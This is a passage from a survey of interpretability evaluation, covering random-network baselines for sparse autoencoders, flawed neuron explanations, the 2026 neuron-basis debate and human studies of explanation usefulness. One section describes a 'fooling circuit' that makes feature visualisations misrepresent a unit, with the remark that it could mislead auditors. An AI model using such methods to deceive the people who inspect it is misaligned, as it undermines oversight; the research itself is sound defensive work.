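Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the random-weights check on larger models with automated scores. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each:

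- the ordinary trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looks different each time

They labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the language model rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

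In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower, which fits Heap and colleagues' report that, in the earlier study, automated scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers. The scores were also insensitive to autoencoder size in a model with a billion parameters, where much smaller autoencoders were clearly worse at rebuilding the activations but their labels scored about as well as those from larger ones.

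The examples show how a random network can score well. In one randomised model, a feature's top texts mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The feature simply responds to the token "Stark", but its label describes nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Another feature responds to "tasks", and its label describes responsibilities and jobs in a professional context. A reader who saw only the labels might think the network had learned these concepts.

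To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy H of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of log 4. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Among the randomised models' features, those with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

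The paper acknowledges that entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is. The control showed that a feature that responds to unrelated inputs also has high entropy, so entropy is informative only together with the label's score.

Heap and colleagues first released the work in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version published at ICLR 2026 has a title about the metrics instead, and it states that the results do not rule out autoencoders capturing something more from trained models than from random ones. The evidence supports this caveat, since the entropy results show a difference between trained and random models that does not appear in the average scores.

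### Why a random network has features

A random network does not erase the structure of its input. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z contains their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are the same and only the directions have changed, so an autoencoder can find the new directions as easily as the old ones. A language model gives each word its own vector, so features for single words survive. NLP researchers had seen the same effect in 2018, when probes on untrained networks did well because they could still recognise each word.

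Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which might add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained autoencoders on the output. Data without sparse structure became nearly as easy to describe with a few features as data that had it from the start. Word vectors also became easier to describe after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the data's sparsity or adding to it matters more in transformers.

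If the first explanation is right, random networks should do worse where the input isn't already divided into meaningful pieces. In chess, for example, no single symbol in the record of a game corresponds to a useful concept like a fork. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Measures that separate trained from random

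Some measures do distinguish trained language models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained Pythia model with the same model before training. The trained model's autoencoders did much better when a classifier had to detect a concept from a few features, and slightly better on automated labels. But this comparison is not quite fair, as *SAEBench* points out, because an ordinary probe on the full activations was also more accurate for the trained model, at 94% compared with 84%.

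Two further tests gave opposite results. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, and the trained model scored higher. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected, and the random model scored higher. Chanin later audited both tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeating them with different random seeds and on artificial autoencoders with known answers. Both tests failed several checks, and Chanin advises against using either, so these results are weak evidence.

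*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares three authors with Heap and colleagues' paper, studies computation instead of activations by measuring how much each output feature of a part of the network depends on each input feature. In trained models, each output feature depended on relatively few input features, while the dependence was always much less sparse in random models. This difference answers the random-network problem better than a higher label score does, because structure inherited from the text would not by itself produce it.

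Another response is to change how researchers score features. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* notes that the usual scores don't separate the quality of a feature from the quality of its label, and adapts the tests to work without written labels. That would help with labels like the one for "Stark", but a feature for one token would still be easy to predict, so the tests would not distinguish trained from random networks unless they also measured how complex the feature is.

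### Autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, while Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

The first experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Each feature had a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. Four kinds of autoencoder each had exactly 3,200 features to learn. Reconstruction was measured by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoders reached about 0.71. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

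Rare features are easy to miss because they contribute little to total activity. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about three-fifths of it. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the same three autoencoders still reached about 0.67 when every feature was equally common, and one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well from the wrong directions, though the right ones can sometimes be found.

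Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In one, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed. Training adjusted everything else.

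They tested how well one feature could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and how cleanly someone could edit a fact. For example, copying feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should move Paris to Japan in the model's answers but leave its language as French. The results for one type of autoencoder were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
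|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained autoencoders on automated labels (0.87 versus 0.90), identifying concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing (0.73 versus 0.72).

No single baseline did as well as the trained autoencoder on both concepts and editing, so "match" overstates the result. The figures for the two tasks come from different baselines. Guessing scores 0.5 on the concept task. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5, and the random decoder's 0.55 is a poor result. Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the training with three random seeds for several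 layers, models and types of autoencoder. The fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

The most successful baseline is also only partly random, because its directions can move as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the baseline's directions have practically no chance of matching a given concept closely, but they can still align with it far more than random directions would. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the concept score from 0.66 to 0.64.

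Even so, much of each score does not depend on having learned the right directions. Among 73,728 features, some will line up with any concept by chance. The encoder can also partly make up for a random dictionary by learning which directions to use for each token. On average, 160 random directions capture at most 7% of a vector in 2,304 dimensions, but an encoder that learned which 160 to use reached 43%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. An autoencoder that clearly beat these baselines would have better evidence in its favour.

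### Explanations that the evidence does not determine

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these findings as cases of a wider problem. It uses "dead salmon" to mean a system that is known to lack the mechanism in question but for which a complete analysis still returns an explanation. A standard statistical correction removes the easy cases. The hard cases are results that are far better than chance but no better than those from a random network, such as the label scores in Heap and colleagues' largest model.

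The paper separates four ways for an explanation to go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a network stores a concept along a curve, no single direction will describe it.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when researchers take a good label score as proof that a network has learned a concept.

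More data and repeated runs help with estimation error, and random networks expose many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with. The paper defines it by treating an explanation e as a simple model that answers questions about the network. Its error is

L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

where the average runs over the chosen questions q, and D measures how far apart two answers are. The questions identify an explanation only if a single one has the lowest error.

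Suppose a network has separate features for "red" and "triangle", with directions at right angles, but every triangle in the data is red and every red thing is a triangle. An autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with two features of strength 1, or with one "red triangle" feature of strength √2 (about 1.41). The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the two separate features and about 1.41λ for the combined one, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the combined feature. Adding a picture of a blue triangle would correct this, but adding more data like the original would not.

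The paper calls this kind of ambiguity underspecification and recommends narrowing the range of permitted explanations. That advice is risky, because in the example a preference for sparsity selects the wrong answer. Asking more varied questions is safer, and asking fewer can only leave more explanations tied. Autoencoders show signs of underspecification. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each finds the network's one true set of features.

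*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the successful fixes for such failures so far, such as weaker probes and random baselines, have mostly been statistical remedies under other names. This is its answer to researchers who might expect better methods to fix the failures one at a time. The paper does not dispute the belief that a network runs one particular algorithm, but says that researchers who hold it still need evidence that singles that algorithm out. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to form hypotheses. Browsing features and finding a base64 detector would qualify, but a claim that the model uses the detector would need a test.

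Besides using a fully random network as the comparison, researchers can randomise a single block, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained model. Each comparison rules out a different explanation. Leaving the trained embeddings in place, as Heap and colleagues did in one version, shows how much a finding depends on them. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic significance test, because the probability that the trained network would score higher than all of them by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

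The ICLR version of Heap and colleagues' paper, like *The Dead Salmons*, cites the 2018 randomisation test for saliency maps, so it inherited the idea. Korznikov and colleagues do not cite the 2018 paper, although their title echoes its title, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They do cite Heap and colleagues, and probably inherited the idea through them.

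## 2020–2026: Neuron explanations, their failures and the return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons. Their doubts rested partly on tools that describe what a neuron responds to, and several studies between 2020 and 2023 found serious faults in those tools. In 2026, researchers re-examined neurons with better tools and reached more hopeful conclusions.

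### Top examples and synthetic images

Researchers usually find out what a neuron detects in one of two ways. They can run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most. Or they can make an image for the purpose, which they call feature visualisation. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation a(x):

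new x = x + η ∇a(x)

where η is a small step size. In the toy classifier, the gradient of the first neuron is (2, −1), so the program brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one until it reaches the picture (1, 0). In a deep network, the plain procedure produces noisy patterns, so researchers add constraints that make the images look more natural.

Synthetic images are meant to avoid the misleading correlations in photographs. A dog's eye usually appears in a dog's face, so photographs may not show which of the two a neuron detects. A synthetic image should contain only what activates the neuron. The Circuits researchers relied heavily on such images.

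Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images of what a unit responds to help people predict its activations. Participants saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

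Photographs had an advantage in this test, because the participants were judging other photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a task that more directly tested the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different place, and chose which they thought activated the unit more. To answer, a participant has to know which part of the photograph affects the unit's activation.

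Crowdworkers who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 68% with synthetic images and to 66–67% with photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of synthetic images and photographs. Synthetic images helped, but had no clear advantage over the other images, even on the task that should have suited them best.

### Visualisations of the wrong thing

In 2023, researchers showed that a synthetic image can have nothing to do with how a unit treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a "fooling circuit" that makes a feather detector look like a donut detector. It works because a simple classifier can tell photographs from synthetic images at every stage of their creation. The deceptive unit's activation is

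A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where D is the activation of a donut unit, F is that of a feather unit, E is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and k is a large number, say 100. For a photograph of feathers with D = 0 and F = 8, the first term is zero and A is 8. During visualisation E is 0, so the second term vanishes and A equals D. The program then draws a donut, although the unit ignores donuts in photographs.

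Geirhos and colleagues used this trick to shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used a second trick to make all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same image without changing that network's accuracy. A company could use such methods to mislead an auditor who relies on feature visualisation.

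Most networks contain no fooling circuit, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that pairs of photographs averaged 1 if they came from the same class and 0 if they came from different classes. Synthetic images scored roughly 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two-thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. A synthetic cat could reasonably differ from a real one in colour and texture, but the two should cause similar activations in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

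There is also a mathematical limit, because a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. The functions x, x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ all rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 their values are 0.5, 0.001 and 0.999. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them cannot guarantee better predictions of its activation on other inputs than always guessing the midpoint. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

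Mechanistic interpretability researchers had adopted feature visualisation from computer vision, and XAI researchers supplied this check. The paper cites the randomisation test for saliency maps as its model, and Been Kim worked on both.

### One neuron with several meanings

Top examples have a related weakness, since they show only the extremes of one dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can change completely with the choice of dataset. The Quora questions that most activated "neuron 221" were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

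Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, but also for 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Suppose the vectors are (3, 1) for questions about songs and (1, 2) for questions about maths, both from Quora, and (2, 8) for sentences about dates and (1, 9) for sentences about biology, both from Wikipedia. The first coordinate seems to detect songs in Quora and dates in Wikipedia, while the second seems to detect maths in Quora and biology in Wikipedia. Nearly any direction will have some cluster of similar sentences at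 its far end, so its top examples will look consistent even if the direction has no single meaning.

In their BERT study, Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. They built on *Network Dissection* and on concept activation vectors, which two of them had helped to develop. Mechanistic researchers inherited the warning. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda's paper on the patching illusion, cites both the BERT study and the saliency randomisation test.

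### Descriptions written by a language model

A large language model has too many neurons for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They tested each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. About 1,700 descriptions scored at least 0.8.

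Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of those 1,700. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the phrases that fit its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the description. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday.

Within this group, these results were almost uncorrelated with GPT-4's scores (−0.1), because the texts used for GPT-4's scores can miss errors in a description. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000", but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001", and one text in a thousand mentions 2001. The chance that any of the five random texts mentions 2001 is only about 0.5%, so the wrong description will probably get a perfect score. Phrases sampled from the description would include 2001 and show that the neuron doesn't respond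 to it.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as responding to years, they used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", patched in the neuron's activation from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. A single neuron might still contribute, because other neurons in the same layer often have similar descriptions and could compensate for the change.

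*Network Dissection* had already automatically assigned labels from a fixed list in 2017, and in 2022 Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, which writes short phrases describing units in image models. Huang and colleagues cite MILAN as an earlier example of the same approach and one of the few that also checked its descriptions by changing the model. Their own intervention comes directly from causal mediation analysis and from interchange interventions, which Geiger had helped develop.

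### The right set of coordinates

Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied the coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a marker token. Those coordinates are not neurons like the toy classifier's, which each pass their own total through a function such as ReLU. Arora and colleagues suspect that this step matters, because it gives the neurons' own axes a special status.

Suppose two neurons have totals of (1, −1). ReLU changes them to (1, 0). If the network instead applied ReLU along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the totals would be (√2, 0), ReLU would not change them, and converting them back would give (1, −1). So the result depends on the axes. The block of neurons then multiplies its activations by a matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. No ReLU is applied to that output, so its coordinates are no more special than any others.

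Most earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders had used these outputs. Arora and colleagues searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs. When they used relevance patching to choose the components, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neurons about as efficient as sparse autoencoder features. In another task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

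A small circuit is easier to study, but its neurons may still be hard to understand. Researchers turned to that problem later in the year.

### Cammarata's change of mind

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project that described GPT-2's neurons. That project found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata later joined the interpretability company Goodfire and, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), blamed the earlier pessimism on weak tools and flawed architectures.

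In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign, or "pole", can have its own meaning. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates in the essay that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata also withdraws some of the original evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* had described a car feature as spread over dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with modern architectural improvements, keeping the same size and data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

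The essay attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that gradually acquire related meanings. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Its top examples alone would make these meanings look unrelated. Tools can also miss such connections. One examined only the text before each token, so it did not show that some seemingly unrelated activations of a "Titanic" neuron occurred where the next word was "boat".

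### Testing the new descriptions

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A neuron's effect on the model's predictions therefore comes mostly from its strongest activations.

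They then traced what activated each neuron in different contexts and how later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did have several unrelated roles. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
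- A language model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron detects. Distinguishing Colorado from Wyoming would be harder, and Huang and colleagues had shown that descriptions fail on such near misses. The second test is more demanding because it measures an effect on the model. The third applies the idea of feature visualisation to text but starts from the description, so success is evidence that the description is right about the extremes.

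The paper also includes random-direction baselines, the kind of control that had exposed the problem in BERT.

### What counts as one concept

Anthropic researchers published two posts on neurons later that month. One of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what a neuron contributes to the output, not just what activates it. Each time a neuron fires, it adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the token's vector. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

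One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. An automated description of when it activates did not mention John. The 1% figure is therefore compatible with the old finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

The figure also depends on the J-lens, the tool that translates a neuron's output into words. It averages gradients over many texts to estimate how a change in one layer would affect the final layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions can corrupt that average, and offer an improved version.

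The studies that seem to favour neurons asked different questions:

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Concepts with a detector after a random rotation of the layer | 80% fewer |
| Arora and colleagues | Size of a circuit built from activations, compared with outputs | About 100 times smaller |
| Cammarata | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Predicting from a description whether a neuron fires, against random text | 95% correct |
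| Shone and Dunlap | Cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what one considers a single thing. An example is the most famous ambiguous neuron, InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars. Cammarata now believes it responds to a V shape that both contain, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The neuron then represents one concept if a V shape counts as one, but someone who wants to know whether the network has seen a cat still can't tell from this neuron alone.

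The same summary records several sceptical reactions. Christopher Potts, who had worked with Huang on the test of GPT-4's descriptions, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

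### How much of the 2017 finding survives

In 2017, Bau and colleagues claimed that a network's own units match human concepts better than rotated units do. The circuit experiment is the best new support for this claim because it also compares two sets of coordinates and offers a reason for the difference. But it measures how many coordinates a circuit needs, not whether people can recognise what they represent. Cammarata's 90% figure for neurons lacks a comparison with random directions. If an audit also found one main function for 90% of random directions, neurons would not be special in this respect.

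The BERT study found no difference between neurons and random directions, but this does not contradict the 2017 result. Its "neurons" were coordinates that did not each pass through a ReLU or similar function, so there was little reason to expect a difference.

*Net2Vec*'s finding that a trained combination of units usually beats the best single unit also still holds. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons from language models to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Neurons are therefore useful starting points that need no extra training, but they are not always the best representation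 of a concept. Cammarata also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Larger models and unfamiliar text

Even if every neuron had a clear description, a model's computation might involve too many of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models.

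Goodfire's figure depends on which blocks are counted. Tigges and colleagues did not alter the one block in the model that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with 7.8% in the chosen blocks alone.

Part of the neurons' clarity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of block depends much less on the token's identity.

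The choice of text raises the same question as in 2021. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that safety researchers need explanations that still work when a model behaves unexpectedly, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description of neuron 221 would probably have passed a test that used only Quora questions. If it had also predicted the neuron's behaviour on Wikipedia, novels and hostile prompts, it would have been much harder to dismiss as an illusion.

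## 2017–2026: Tests of whether explanations are useful

A description of a neuron can be accurate on every kind of text and still not be useful. In 2017, XAI researchers proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding a fault in a model or predicting its next answer. Later experiments found few clear benefits. By 2025, mechanistic interpretability researchers were comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. The results were similarly disappointing, and teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their plans.

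### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by the rule "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. A machine that sorts letters by postcode needs no explanation, but nobody can list every situation a self-driving car might meet or every kind of discrimination a lender should avoid.

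They described three levels of testing:

- **Application-grounded:** Experts do the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses with the help of explanations. Explanations written by people provide an important comparison.
- **Human-grounded:** Lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output.
- **Functionally grounded:** A formal measure, such as how few features a model uses, replaces people altogether.

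The last level is the cheapest, but researchers must first show that its measure predicts success with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table of real tasks and explanation methods, with measured performance in every cell. Researchers could use it to learn which of the cheaper tests to trust. They admitted that filling the table would be expensive.

Jacovi and Goldberg later pointed out that helping people does not make an explanation faithful. But an explanation meant to help people fails if it helps nobody, even if it is faithful.

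### Predicting what a model will do

Two of the simplified tasks became standard. In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that earlier experiments had made forward simulation too easy. Some had tested people on the same examples they explained, and an explanation can reveal the model's answer, as LIME does by displaying the predicted probability. People can also predict a model's answers without understanding it. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanation and answers correctly will match it 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on separate examples and balanced the model's right and wrong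 answers, so that this strategy would score only 50%.

The study's participants were 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics, and they made more than 2,100 predictions. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again.

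Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives rules under which the prediction almost always stays the same, a prototype method, which shows a similar known case, and a decision boundary method, which shows a series of edits that changes the prediction. They also tested a composite of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

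| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on census records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could also have missed moderate benefits.

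The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. The composite was among the best rated, although it brought no clear improvement. This casts doubt on one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's suggestions, to show people pairs of explanations and ask which is better.

Researchers have since replaced the students with language models, which are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation. A capable model may work out the answer from the input alone, much as a student could score well by giving the true answer. Researchers therefore still need to compare predictions with and without explanations, as Hase and Bansal did.

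### Data scientists who trusted too much

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model trained on census records, a short tutorial and one of two popular tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can inspect each curve.

Kaur and colleagues planted faults in the data, based on problems that other data scientists had described in interviews. For 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average. This made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants identified this problem, although Kaur and colleagues asked them directly about age and income. Three noticed that the data contained education twice in different forms, which splits its importance between two features. One noticed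 that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but they could have known this without a tool.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants in the research could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available, and many leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious. This happened even when the explanations were manipulated and nonsensical, though less often among experienced people. The results show that a tool can reassure its user while failing to reveal a fault. The sessions could not test whether people would have done better without a tool, because all 11 participants had one.

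### Faults planted in image classifiers

Most tests of explanations have no known right answer, but researchers can create one by planting a fault in the model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate at classifying backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to rely on the background.

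Saliency maps from 15 methods generally assigned importance to the image background. They were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues reversed the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared each mislabelled image's map with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The structural similarity between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so a map would probably not reveal the wrong label.

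They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells a classifier of dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
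| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

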